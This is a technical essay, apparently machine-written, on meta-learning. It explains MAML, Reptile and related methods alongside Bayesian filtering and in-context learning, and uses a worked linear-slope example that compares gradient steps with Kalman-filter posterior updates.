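# MAML, Bayesian filtering and in-context learning: adapting to new tasks with and without weight updates

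## What it means to adapt to a new task, and the terms needed

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a model trains on many related problems so that it can learn a new problem of the same kind from a few examples. An ordinary model trains on a large amount of data from a single problem, and usually needs more data and another round of training to do something slightly different. Meta-learning aims to avoid most of that data collection and retraining.

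A neural network can adapt to a new problem by changing its weights, the numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed afterwards, or only its activations, the numbers it computes afresh from each input. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, changes the weights by taking a few gradient steps from a starting point that earlier training has prepared. A large language model that picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt changes only its activations. Statisticians have a much older account of learning from a few examples, Bayesian inference, which gives an exact answer for simple problems and is therefore a natural standard for the other two.

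### Tasks, support and query sets, and the two loops

A task is one of a family of related learning problems, each with its own data. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses the example of classifying animal pictures, where telling cats from dogs is one task and telling cats from horses is another. Ten pictures of each species are too few for a standard network to learn either task from scratch. But both tasks depend on much the same skill (finding the animal, then attending to its nose, ears and outline), and a model can learn that skill from the many other pairs of species in the family.

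Each task comes with two small sets of data, a support set and a query set. The learner adapts on the support set, and its error on the query set, which holds further examples from the same task, measures how well it adapted. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) already used the term "support set" for the labelled pictures that its method compares with a new picture in order to label it. Hoppmann and Scholz instead call the two sets a task's training and test data. In "K-shot" learning, the learner gets K examples of the task, or K per class if the task is classification.

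Learning then runs at two speeds. The inner loop is adaptation to one task, from its support set. The outer loop is the slower training across many tasks that prepares for it. Write φ for whatever the outer loop learns, and θ′(φ) for what the inner loop makes of a task's support set when it starts from φ. The outer loop's aim is then:

choose φ to minimise the average, over tasks, of the loss of θ′(φ) on the task's query set.

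So the outer loop scores φ only by performance after adaptation. Finn and colleagues describe the test error on each sampled task as the training error of the meta-learner. The final evaluation needs tasks that the outer loop never used. For each one, φ stays fixed, the inner loop runs on the support set, and the experimenter records the error on the query set.

This scheme doesn't specify the inner loop, which could be gradient descent, a rule learned from data, or just a network that takes the support set as input.

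### What existed by 2016

One family of methods changed the weights, and the rule for changing them could itself be learned. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced the usual hand-written update rule with a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of activations, called its state, from each item to the next. For each weight of the model being trained, this learned optimiser took the gradient as input and produced the change to make. It beat the standard optimisers on the kinds of problem it had trained on. It still worked when the model had twice as many hidden units or one more layer, but failed when the model used a different activation function.

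Finn and colleagues credit Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle with a 2017 method for few-shot image recognition that learned both the initial weights and the optimiser. MAML also learns the initial weights, but updates them with ordinary gradient descent.

The other family leaves the weights unchanged after the outer loop finishes. Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell argued in 1990 that a recurrent network with fixed weights can learn, because the signals circulating in it can store information about the current problem. Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, turned this into a training method. They gave a recurrent network a series of inputs from one function, each accompanied by the correct answer to the previous input, then repeated this with many other functions. Gradient descent on the weights reduced the error over the whole sequence, which was possible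 only if the network got better at inferring each new function. Of the architectures they tried, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose gated cells can hold a value for a long time, succeeded on every set of functions. With its weights frozen, it learned a new quadratic function of two variables from 30 to 35 examples. The same researchers published a fuller account that year in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, which later work usually cites as Hochreiter et al. 2001.

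Two papers from 2016 brought the idea into deep learning at a larger scale. In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) gave a network an external memory it could read and write, and trained it on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters with more than 1,600 classes and only a few examples of each. They shuffled the labels between tasks, so the network could not store which character went with which label in its weights and had to hold that in memory. It was then tested without further training on characters it had never seen, five classes at a time. It classified 82.8% correctly at the second appearance of a class and 94.9% at the fifth, while an LSTM without the external memory reached 49.5% and 63.6%.

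*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) did the same for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Its recurrent network kept its state across all the episodes of one task and lost it when a new task began, so only the state could store knowledge of the current task. On bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds, the network came close to the performance of the Gittins index, a rule that is Bayes-optimal for an endless version of the game. It fell clearly behind in the hardest setting, with 50 machines and 500 pulls (438.9 against 463.7 in average total reward). When the same network was instead trained to copy the Gittins rule's choices, the gap closed. So the architecture could implement a better learning algorithm than the one the outer loop had found.

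*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), another paper on the same approach, notes that the algorithm in the network's activations is separate from the one that trained its weights, and that the two can differ starkly, even in their effective learning rates. So gradient descent in the outer loop is not by itself a reason to expect it in the inner loop.

### Attention and in-context learning

To read from its memory, Santoro and colleagues' network computed a vector called a key, measured the key's similarity to every row of the memory, used the softmax to turn the similarities into positive weights that add up to one, and took the weighted sum of the rows. Attention, the central operation in the transformer architecture behind today's large language models, works similarly. For each position in the input, the network computes a query vector (unrelated to the query set), compares it with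 a key vector from each position it has access to, and adds up a third set of vectors, the values, with weights that depend on how well query and key match. A transformer can therefore still access each earlier example, whereas a recurrent network must compress all its earlier input into a state of fixed size.

In-context learning is adaptation to a task from examples in the input while the weights stay fixed. For example, the input might contain the pairs 1 → 5 and 2 → 6, followed by a 3 on its own, and the model has to supply the missing number. The two pairs are the support set and the 3 is the query. Any inner loop has to happen in the forward pass, the single run of computation from input to output. The networks of 2001 and 2016 could do this because researchers had trained them on tasks in that format. Large language models can do it too, even though they mostly train to predict the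 next piece of ordinary text, which nobody has to lay out as support sets and queries.

### The slope example: prior and posterior

Those two pairs are enough to work through the Bayesian answer. Let every task in a family be a straight line through the origin,

y = wx + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Tasks differ only in their slope w. Across the family the slopes follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. A new task arrives with the support set (x = 1, y = 5) and (x = 2, y = 6). What is its slope?

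The prior is the distribution of slopes across the family, which gives the probability of each value of w before any data from the task are seen. The posterior gives the probability of each value after the data are seen. To compute the posterior, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data given each value of w, and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. In this example, the problem statement includes a formula for the prior. A meta-learner usually has only a supply of tasks, so Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, treat the distribution the tasks come from as the prior.

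Fitting the two points by least squares, without the prior, gives w = 17/5 = 3.4. The Bayesian estimate must lie between this value and the prior mean of 2. Its exact position depends on how much information the two noisy points provide about w compared with the prior over the family of tasks.

### One observation at a time

Bayesian filtering computes the posterior recursively, using the posterior after each observation as the prior for the next. The name comes from engineering, where the unknown often changes over time, as a spacecraft's position does, and the filter has to account for that change between measurements. A task's slope is fixed, so only the updating half of the method matters here.

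For a linear model with Gaussian noise the exact filter is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. Its whole memory of the past is a mean m and a variance P. Särkkä and Svensson (2023), in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, derive the update for linear regression, and for a single slope with noise variance 1 it comes down to four lines:

S = x²P + 1

K = Px / S

new m = m + K(y − xm)

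new P = (1 − Kx)P

The prediction error y − xm is the difference between the observed y and the value predicted from the current mean. S is the predicted variance of that error, the sum of x²P from uncertainty about the slope and 1 from the noise. The Kalman gain K converts the error in y into a correction to the slope estimate, and the update reduces the prediction error at x by a fraction Kx.

The estimate starts with mean m = 2 and variance P = 1. At x = 1, the prediction is 2 and the observation is 5, so the error is 3. S is 2 and the gain is 1/2, so the mean rises by half the error, to 3.5, and the variance falls to 0.5. At x = 2, the prediction is 7 and the observation is 6, so the error is −1. S is 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3 and the gain is (0.5 × 2)/3 = 1/3. The mean falls to 3.5 − 1/3 = 19/6, about 3.17, and the variance falls to 1/6.

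The lower half of the table runs the same calculation with the points in reverse order.

| Order | Point | Predicted y | Error | Gain K | New mean | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | (1, 5) | 2 | 3 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 1/2 |
| As given | (2, 6) | 7 | −1 | 1/3 | 19/6 | 1/6 |
| Reversed | (2, 6) | 4 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.8 | 1/5 |
| Reversed | (1, 5) | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1/6 | 19/6 | 1/6 |

The intermediate values differ, but the final result is the same, and processing both points at once also gives that result. The batch formula uses precision, the reciprocal of variance. The prior has precision 1 and each point adds x², so the total precision is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and the posterior variance is 1/6. The posterior mean is the prior mean times its precision, plus the sum of the products xy, divided by the total precision, which gives (2 + 5 + 12)/6 = 19/6. Särkkä and Svensson note that this agreement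 holds for Bayesian updating in general, provided that the observations are independent given the parameters.

*An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (Pei, Fussell and colleagues, 2017) gives a good intuition for why it works, using two thermometers of different quality on one computer chip. The best weighted average uses both readings, even the poorer one, and weights each by its precision. The precision of the result is the sum of the two precisions. Further readings can be added to the running average one at a time without making the final estimate worse. In the slope example, the point (2, 6) taken alone gives a slope of 6/2 = 3, with variance 1/4 and so precision 4. The running estimate before adding this point is 3.5 with precision 2, so weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give 19/6 again. Pei and colleagues also note that these weights minimise the variance among linear estimators whether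 or not the noise is Gaussian, although without Gaussian distributions the mean and variance may not describe the whole posterior.

### What the variance is for

The variance of 1/6 measures epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the task itself that more data can remove. More data about the slope will not reduce the noise in the next y. The variance of a prediction is the sum of the epistemic variance and the noise variance. For a query at x = 3, the posterior prediction has a mean of 9.5 and a variance of 9/6 + 1 = 2.5, of which 1.5 is epistemic. Before the learner had seen any data, the prediction had a mean of 6 and a variance of 10, of which 9 was epistemic.

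In the linear Gaussian case, the posterior variance depends on the x values but not on the y values. The first point alone suggests a slope of 5 and the second a slope of 3, yet the posterior would be exactly as narrow if they had agreed. This is correct given the assumptions, but it means the posterior variance is only as reliable as the assumed noise variance and prior.

A learner that returned only the number 19/6 would be giving a point estimate, a single best value with no measure of its uncertainty. A common choice is the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate, the value at which the posterior is highest. For a Gaussian posterior it equals the mean, so here both are 19/6. For the query at x = 3, the point estimate gives the same best guess as the full posterior, 9.5. But the learner needs the posterior variance to weight a third observation correctly. If that observation is at x = 1, the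 correct gain is 1/7. A learner that had kept only the mean could not work that out, and if it used the prior variance of 1 instead, its gain would be 1/2 and it would adjust its estimate 3.5 times as much as it should.

Like the calculation in the table, a gradient step on the squared error moves the slope in proportion to the prediction error. However, an ordinary gradient step does not carry a variance from one observation to the next.

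The other question is what a network computes when it reads examples with its weights fixed. It has to turn (1, 5), (2, 6) and a lone 3 into a prediction, and it could do this with the filter's calculation, with gradient descent carried out in the activations, or with something that resembles neither. An early hint comes from the 2001 LSTM that learned to learn quadratics. Younger and colleagues found a signal inside it that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples read, and they suspected that the network used it to give early errors more influence. A Kalman gain behaves in much the same way. For repeated observations at x = 1 in the slope example, it runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But a gradient method with a decaying step size can follow the same schedule, so the signal doesn't establish which calculation the network performs.

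## MAML adapts by a few gradient steps (from 2017)

MAML's inner loop is ordinary gradient descent starting from the weights φ, so we know what it computes. Finn and colleagues called the method model-agnostic because it needs only a model that gradient descent can train and a loss that varies smoothly with the weights. The same procedure therefore works for regression, classification and reinforcement learning.

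### The two updates and the meta-gradient

Training repeats one round many times. Each round begins with a batch of tasks drawn from the family. For each task, the inner loop computes the gradient of the support-set loss at φ and takes a step of size α against it:

θ′ = φ − α ∇L_support(φ)

The outer loop then changes φ, with a step size β of its own, in the direction that lowers the query loss of θ′, summed over the batch:

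φ ← φ − β × (sum over tasks of the gradient of L_query(θ′) with respect to φ)

The next round discards the adapted weights θ′ and starts from the new φ.

The outer gradient, usually called the meta-gradient, takes more work than an ordinary one because φ affects the query loss only through θ′. Musavi and Dullerud (2023), in *Convergence of Gradient-based MAML in LQR*, write it out for a family of linear control problems. For one task and one inner step it is

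meta-gradient = (I − αH) ∇L_query(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the support loss at φ, the matrix of its second derivatives. The gradient on the right gives the direction in which the adapted weights should have been different. The factor (I − αH) converts that into a direction for φ. Where the support loss curves steeply, the inner step undoes part of any change to φ, so the factor is small and the outer loop gains little by moving φ that way. Several inner steps contribute one such factor each.

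For a network with a million weights, H would have a trillion entries, but the calculation only needs the product of H with a single vector, which an extra backward pass through the network supplies. The outer problem is also harder than the inner one. Even for control tasks that all share the same dynamics, Musavi and Dullerud could prove only that MAML reaches an initialization where the meta-gradient is close to zero, which may not be the best one.

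### One step on the slope example

In the slope example the model has a single weight, the slope. Take half the sum of squared errors as the loss. Its gradient is then minus the sum of x times the prediction error. Starting from 2, the errors on (1, 5) and (2, 6) are 3 and 2, so the gradient is −(1 × 3 + 2 × 2) = −7 and one step gives

θ′ = 2 + 7α

With α = 1/6 this is 19/6, exactly the posterior mean. (Finn and colleagues write the squared loss without the half, which doubles the gradient, so in their convention the same step needs α = 1/12.)

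Would MAML find these values? Let s be the sum of x² over the support inputs, which is 5 here. After one step from φ, the remaining error in the slope is

θ′ − w = (1 − αs)(φ − w) + α × (sum of x times noise)

Averaged over the family of tasks and over the noise, the squared error is

(1 − αs)² [(φ − 2)² + 1] + α²s

The best start is φ = 2, the mean slope of the family. With that start, setting the derivative of the expected squared error with respect to α to zero gives 1 − αs = α, so α = 1/(1 + s) = 1/6. The expected squared error is then also 1/6, which equals the posterior variance and is the lowest any estimator can achieve. Finn and colleagues allow the outer loop to learn α along with φ, and here it would learn α = 1/6.

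This agreement holds only for support inputs 1 and 2. The table keeps α at 1/6 and changes the support set.

| Support set | Sum of x × error at the start | One step with α = 1/6 | Exact posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 6) | 4 | 2.67 | 2.8 |
| (1, 5) and (2, 6) | 7 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

For a single point at x = 1, the best step size would be 1/2. Averaging the loss over the support set instead of summing it helps a little, but the best α for the pair is then 1/3, still different from the 1/2 for the single point. Extra data can also make the estimate worse. A third point at x = 3 raises s to 14, so the factor 1 − αs becomes −4/3. The step then overshoots and, noise aside, leaves the slope further from the true value than it started.

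Taking more steps on the same two points also moves the estimate away from the posterior mean. A second step gives 3.36, and later steps approach the least-squares value of 3.4, which doesn't depend on the starting value. The number of steps, like α, therefore determines how much the starting value influences the estimate, and Bayesian interpretations of MAML build on this relationship.

Ordinary training on the pooled data of all tasks would also arrive at a slope of 2, so with only one weight, MAML's starting point is no better than that of plain pretraining. In a neural network, the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others, so gradient steps on the same support set can have very different effects from two different starting points. Any advantage for MAML must come from this difference.

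### Dropping the second derivatives

First-order MAML leaves out the factor (I − αH) and applies the query gradient, still computed at θ′, directly to φ. In the slope example, suppose training has only reached φ = 0, with α = 1/6, and the task has one query point at (3, 10). The inner step gives θ′ = 17/6, which predicts 8.5 at x = 3, 1.5 too low. The query gradient is −3 × 1.5 = −4.5. The Hessian of the support loss is s = 5, so the full meta-gradient is (1 − 5/6) × (−4.5) = −0.75, while first-order MAML uses −4.5.

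Since every task here has the same Hessian, the omission only makes the outer steps six times as large, and both versions settle at 2. The omission matters when the inner step overshoots. With α = 1/4, the factor is −1/4, and the first-order version leaves out the minus sign, so it pushes φ away from 2 on average.

Omitting the second derivatives barely changed accuracy in Finn and colleagues' image experiments. They tested the model on distinguishing five new classes from miniImageNet, a set of colour photographs from 100 classes. With one labelled example per class, full MAML classified 48.70% correctly and the first-order version 48.07%, a difference well inside the confidence intervals of nearly two points. With five examples per class, the results were 63.11% and 63.15%. Computation was about 33% faster without the second derivatives. Finn and colleagues suggest as a partial explanation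 that networks with ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, are locally almost linear, so their second derivatives are small. The inner step size α of 0.01 must also have helped, since the missing term is α times H.

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, went further with Reptile, which does without the query gradient as well. Reptile trains on one task for a while and then moves φ part of the way towards the weights it reached:

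φ ← φ + ε(θ′ − φ)

With one inner step, θ′ − φ is the negative support gradient times α, so Reptile reduces to ordinary training on the pooled tasks. It differs from ordinary training only with two or more inner steps. Nichol and colleagues found that first-order methods did well on established few-shot image benchmarks.

That does not carry over to every problem. In *Meta-Learning for Data-Efficient Plant Growth Estimation via Vision Transformers and Fuzzy Clustering* (2026), MAML beat Reptile in all 20 random seeds on both a cucumber and a lettuce dataset. The paper attributes this to MAML's second derivatives, but Reptile also lacks MAML's query gradient, so the comparison can't isolate their effect. The paper also tested Meta-SGD, a variant of MAML that learns a separate step size for each weight. It was significantly worse than MAML on lettuce and not significantly better on cucumber,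 so learning the step size, which works perfectly in the slope example, is less dependable in a large network.

Implicit MAML, a variant from 2019, keeps the second derivatives but avoids differentiating through the inner steps. Its inner loop minimises the support loss plus a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from φ, and its meta-gradient depends only on the point where the minimisation ends. On the slope example with λ = 1, the minimum is at (17 + 2)/(5 + 1) = 19/6 for both points and (5 + 2)/(1 + 1) = 3.5 for the first point alone. Both values are exact posterior means, obtained with the same λ.

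### The experiments of 2017

Finn and colleagues began with regression on sine waves. Each task was one curve, with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a phase between 0 and π, and the inputs lay between −5 and 5. The model was a network with two hidden layers of 40 units. They used MAML to train it to do well after one gradient step of size 0.01 on ten points. For comparison, they trained the same network on all the curves together and then fine-tuned it on each new curve with a tuned step size. The table gives the mean squared error on new curves when each method had only five points.

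| Gradient steps on the new curve | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Pretraining on all curves, then fine-tuning | 2.41 | 2.23 | 2.19 |

MAML kept improving with further gradient steps, although it had been trained for only one. In the slope example, extra steps make the estimate slightly worse on average because they fit the noise, but the points on the sine waves have no noise. When all the points lay in one half of the input range, the adapted network still predicted the other half of the curve, so the initial weights must have encoded something about the shape that all the curves share.

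The pretraining baseline had a serious handicap because different curves give different outputs for the same input. A network trained on all of them at once learns roughly their average and, as Finn and colleagues acknowledge, may learn little else about the family. They also trained 500 networks, each on one curve, and used the mean of their weights as a starting point. The error after one step from there ranged from 2.91 to 7.18.

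On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, a MAML network without convolutional layers reached 89.7% accuracy with five new classes and one example of each, compared with 82.8% for Santoro and colleagues' memory-augmented network. With five examples, MAML reached 97.5%. Finn and colleagues compared this with 94.9% for the older network, but that network had seen only four labelled examples of a class at that point. The two groups also divided the characters into training and test sets differently. A convolutional network trained with MAML reached 98.7% with one example, narrowly ahead of the specialised image methods of the time. On miniImageNet, where guessing would give 20%, it reached 48.70%, compared with 43.56% for matching networks and 28.86% for a fine-tuning baseline.

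The reinforcement-learning tests included a simulated two-legged "cheetah" that had to run either forwards or backwards, depending on the task. No single policy can do well at both. The MAML policy's average return was −51 before adaptation, and one gradient step raised it to 293. Finn and colleagues also tried an inner loop that kept the network's weights fixed and changed only a small vector of extra inputs. Adapting the vector gave no improvement on the cheetah problem, and on Omniglot with five classes and one example per class it scored 94.9%, compared with MAML's 98.7%.

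### What the inner loop changes

These results show that MAML works, but not how. The gradient steps might substantially change the network for each task, or the initial weights might already provide features good enough for every task, leaving only the output layer to adjust. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tried to determine which is true. The output layer, or head, has to change either way because each task assigns its classes to the output units afresh, so the question was whether the rest of the network, the body, also changes substantially.

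They trained networks on miniImageNet with standard MAML, then froze some layers during the inner loop at test time. With one example per class, accuracy was 46.9% when every layer could adapt and 46.3% when only the head could. With five examples per class, adapting only the head lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 61.0%, a small loss but larger than the variation between runs. They also compared each layer's activations before and after adaptation on a similarity score from 0 to 1. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. This pattern was already present a third of the way through training.

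If the body hardly changes, the inner loop may not need to update it during training either. Raghu and colleagues' method ANIL ("almost no inner loop") therefore adapts only the head, in both training and testing. Another version, NIL ("no inner loop"), does no adaptation at test time. It discards the head, compares the new picture's features with those of each support picture, and weights the support labels by similarity, as matching networks do.

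| Accuracy (%) | MAML | ANIL | NIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example | 46.9 | 46.7 | 48.0 |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes, 5 examples | 63.1 | 61.5 | 62.2 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example | 93.7 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples | 96.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 |

On the cheetah's forwards-or-backwards task, ANIL averaged a return of 363, compared with 170 for MAML. It was also 1.7 times as fast per training step and 4.1 times as fast when adapting.

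The NIL column matters most for comparing weight changes with activation changes, because it shows that a network trained with an inner loop of gradient descent can handle a new image task without any gradient steps, by comparing activations. The inner loop still helps during training. Raghu and colleagues also applied the NIL test to networks trained in other ways, using miniImageNet with one example per class. Features from MAML training gave 48.4% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for features from ordinary classification over all the training classes and 32.9% for those of an untrained network. Joint training on all the tasks without a task-specific head gave 26.5%, worse than no training, probably because the tasks require contradictory outputs, the same problem that spoiled pretraining on sine waves.

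Reusing features is reasonable when the test images resemble the training images, but it may be less suitable when they don't. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites BOIL, a method that adapts the body and outperformed both MAML and ANIL on test tasks from a different dataset.

Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, examined the updates themselves on tasks unlike image classification. In their simplest family, each task is to generate sequences that alternate between two symbols, such as 5 42 5 42. After MAML training, a transformer could learn any such task from one gradient step on 100 example sequences, scoring 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then added the weights adapted to the pair (1, 5) to those for (2, 6) and subtracted those for (2, 5). The resulting network generates 1 6 1 6 without having been trained on that pair, and the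 score across 100 such combinations was again 1.00. Because all these networks start from the same weights, this amounts to adding and subtracting their gradient steps. Each step must therefore be close to a sum of one part for the first symbol and another for the second.

For transformers, the arithmetic worked less well on tasks that depend on odd and even counts (0.79). It failed completely when the networks came from different MAML starts. Tenenbaum and McCoy did not freeze any layers, and they point out that in the simplest family, a small group of weights that map positions to symbols could do all the adapting. Their results are therefore compatible with feature reuse. They add that the start determines both the network's initial features and the directions in which the gradient can move it.

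### What one gradient step can represent

A recurrent network can in principle learn any rule for turning a support set into predictions, whereas MAML's rule is always gradient descent. *Meta-Learning and Universality* (Finn and Levine, 2017) proved that this restriction doesn't limit what MAML can learn if the network is deep enough. After a single gradient step, a deep enough ReLU network can approximate any continuous function of the support set and a query input over a bounded range, provided the function doesn't depend on the order of the support examples.

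The proof constructs such a network. One example can change a single weight matrix only by a matrix of rank one, which carries little information, but it can change a product of N matrices in successive layers by a matrix of rank N. The construction stores the example in these layers. Information about x arrives in the forward pass, and information about y arrives through the gradient in the backward pass. Later layers read out both and compute the desired answer. The label must therefore be recoverable from the gradient. This is true for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, but not for absolute error, whose gradient shows only whether the prediction was too high or too low.

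In the slope example, the posterior mean for support sets of a given size is a function of this kind. A deep network could therefore produce it in one gradient step for any pair of distinct inputs in a bounded range, whereas the one-weight model with a fixed α cannot. But the constructed network uses the gradient only to pass on the labels, and the step need not reduce the loss in the usual sense. The theorem also does not establish whether the outer loop would find such weights.

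Finn and Levine found that depth helps in practice. They had networks with about 40,000 weights infer a cubic polynomial from 40 points with one gradient step. MAML improved as they spread the same number of weights over more layers, while a network that received the coefficients directly gained nothing beyond one hidden layer. They also took a network trained with five inner steps on Omniglot and ran it for 100. Its test accuracy did not fall, though it had only one example of each of 20 characters. A randomly initialised network fitted the 20 examples perfectly but did badly on new ones.

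### MAML against plain pretraining

By the early 2020s many researchers believed that ordinary pretraining, with only the last layer fitted to the new task, was better than MAML at few-shot image classification. *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* (Miranda, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 21 benchmarks, using the same architecture and optimiser and training both to convergence. It measured differences in standard deviations of accuracy across tasks, where anything under 0.2 is by convention small. On average, pretraining was ahead by 0.09 on benchmarks whose tasks were similar to one another, and MAML was ahead by 0.11 on those whose tasks were diverse. The differences were much larger on some individual datasets. Pretraining was ahead by as much as 1.3 on a dataset of textures, and full MAML by 1.0 on one of bird species. The choice of method can therefore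 matter a good deal for a particular dataset, and task diversity alone is a weak guide to it.

The benchmarks overstate how well few-shot methods work. On Omniglot and miniImageNet, the test classes are new, but they come from the same collection of images as the training classes. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, measured the effect on eight datasets with three methods that classify by comparing features. Training beforehand on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by 33.4 percentage points over no such training, while training on a different dataset raised it by 23.8. They did not test MAML, but its 2017 image results come from the same kind of benchmark and probably overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar type of image.

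Outside image classification, recent comparisons favour MAML more clearly. When Tenenbaum and McCoy pretrained their networks on the same sequences for the same number of updates, the networks failed to adapt quickly, scoring below 0.1. They could learn each task perfectly, but only with much longer training on it. These are small synthetic tasks that contradict one another, as the sine waves did, and pretraining works worst on such tasks.

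*Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (Bryan, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compares MAML with ordinary pretraining and single-session training on real measurements. The model predicts how a monkey's brain will respond to stimulation with light, and each recording session is a new task. The paper uses first-order MAML with an inner loop that adapts only a vector of 15 numbers, much like the extra inputs that had done poorly in 2017. With 1,000 calibration examples from a new session, a model trained on that session alone explained 17% of the variance in the responses. Ordinary pretraining on earlier sessions, with the same architecture, raised this to 35%, and MAML raised it to 40%. About three quarters of MAML's improvement therefore came simply from having data from earlier sessions. With 5,000 examples, the model trained on one session reached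 40% and MAML reached 42%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

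## MAML read as Bayesian inference, and attempts to give it uncertainty (from 2018)

In the slope example, one gradient step with α = 1/6 gives exactly the posterior mean. Grant, Finn and colleagues argued in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) that such agreement is general. They interpreted MAML's outer loop as estimating a prior from the data of many tasks, and its inner loop as finding a point estimate under that prior. The outer-loop claim needs only one approximation. The inner-loop claim is exact for linear models, though in a weaker sense than it first appears, and only approximate for neural networks.

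### From the marginal likelihood to MAML's objective

The Bayesian model here has two levels. Each task has its own parameters w, drawn from a prior that depends on φ, and the task's data depend on w. The probability of everything observed, given φ, is then

p(all data | φ) = product over tasks of ∫ p(task's data | w) p(w | φ) dw

This is the marginal likelihood. The integral averages over every possible value of w rather than using a single one. Choosing the φ that maximizes this likelihood is called empirical Bayes, because it estimates the prior from the data.

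In the slope example the prior was given, but empirical Bayes could have recovered it from many tasks. If every task has support inputs 1 and 2, its least-squares slope is its true slope plus an error of variance 1/5, so across tasks the least-squares slopes have mean 2 and variance 1.2. Maximising the marginal likelihood then gives a prior mean of 2 and a prior variance of 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.

With a neural network, w stands for all the weights and the integral is intractable. Grant and colleagues replace it with the value at a single point θ′:

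−log p(all data | φ) ≈ sum over tasks of −log p(query set | θ′)

If θ′ comes from taking one or a few gradient steps from φ on the support set, the right-hand side is MAML's outer objective. The usual losses fit this form because squared error and cross-entropy are both negative log-likelihoods, up to constants.

One detail gets lost in the replacement. The integral covers all of a task's data, while MAML scores only the query set. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, and Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2019), in *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference*, both write the target more precisely, as the probability of the query set given the support set:

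p(query set | support set, φ) = ∫ p(query set | w) p(w | support set, φ) dw

MAML then amounts to putting the whole posterior p(w | support set, φ) on the single value θ′. Nguyen and colleagues also derive MAML's gradient step from a prior concentrated entirely on φ. That can't be meant literally, because no data could move the estimate away from φ under such a prior, so the prior needs some width for the inner loop to count as inference.

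### When k gradient steps equal a MAP estimate

For linear least squares, a suitable prior exists. Running an iterative method from a starting value and stopping early is equivalent to solving the least-squares problem with a penalty that keeps the solution near that value. H. E. Fleming showed this in 1990 for matrices of full rank, and Reginaldo Santos's *Equivalence of regularization and truncated iteration for general ill-posed problems* (1996) removed that restriction. Removing it matters for few-shot learning because a model often has more weights than examples.

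The argument is short. Take a direction in weight space in which the support loss has curvature λ. Each gradient step of size α multiplies the distance to the least-squares solution by 1 − αλ. After k steps the estimate is therefore a weighted average of the start and the least-squares solution, with weight (1 − αλ)^k on the start. A MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior centred on the start, with variance q and noise variance 1, is a weighted average of the same two values, with weight 1/(1 + qλ) on the start. The two agree if

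q = [(1 − αλ)^(−k) − 1] / λ

With many weights there is one such q for each eigenvector of the Hessian. Put the eigenvectors in the columns of a matrix O and the curvatures on the diagonal of Λ, and the implied prior covariance is

Q = O Λ⁻¹ [(I − αΛ)^(−k) − I] Oᵀ

From this, Grant and colleagues conclude that for linear regression with squared error, MAML is exactly empirical Bayes with a MAP estimate.

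### The implied prior on the slope example

The slope example has one direction, whose curvature is the sum of x² over the support set. α stays at 1/6 in the table.

| Support set | Steps | Curvature | Weight left on the start | Implied prior variance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) and (2, 6) | 1 | 5 | 1/6 | 1 | 3.17 |
| (1, 5) | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| (2, 6) | 1 | 4 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 2.67 |
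| (1, 5) and (2, 6) | 2 | 5 | 1/36 | 7 | 3.36 |

Every estimate in the last column is the correct MAP estimate for the prior variance beside it. But that variance depends on which points are collected and how long the optimiser runs, while the slopes in the family have variance 1 regardless. The variance in the table therefore does not describe a prior in the usual sense.

For any number of steps, q grows with the curvature as long as the steps don't overshoot, so the implied prior becomes looser as the data become more informative. Compared with a learner that keeps the prior fixed, gradient descent tuned for medium-sized support sets changes its estimate too little when data are scarce and too much when they are plentiful. Adding a third point at x = 3 makes the step overshoot, and the implied variance is then −0.125, which no Gaussian prior can have.

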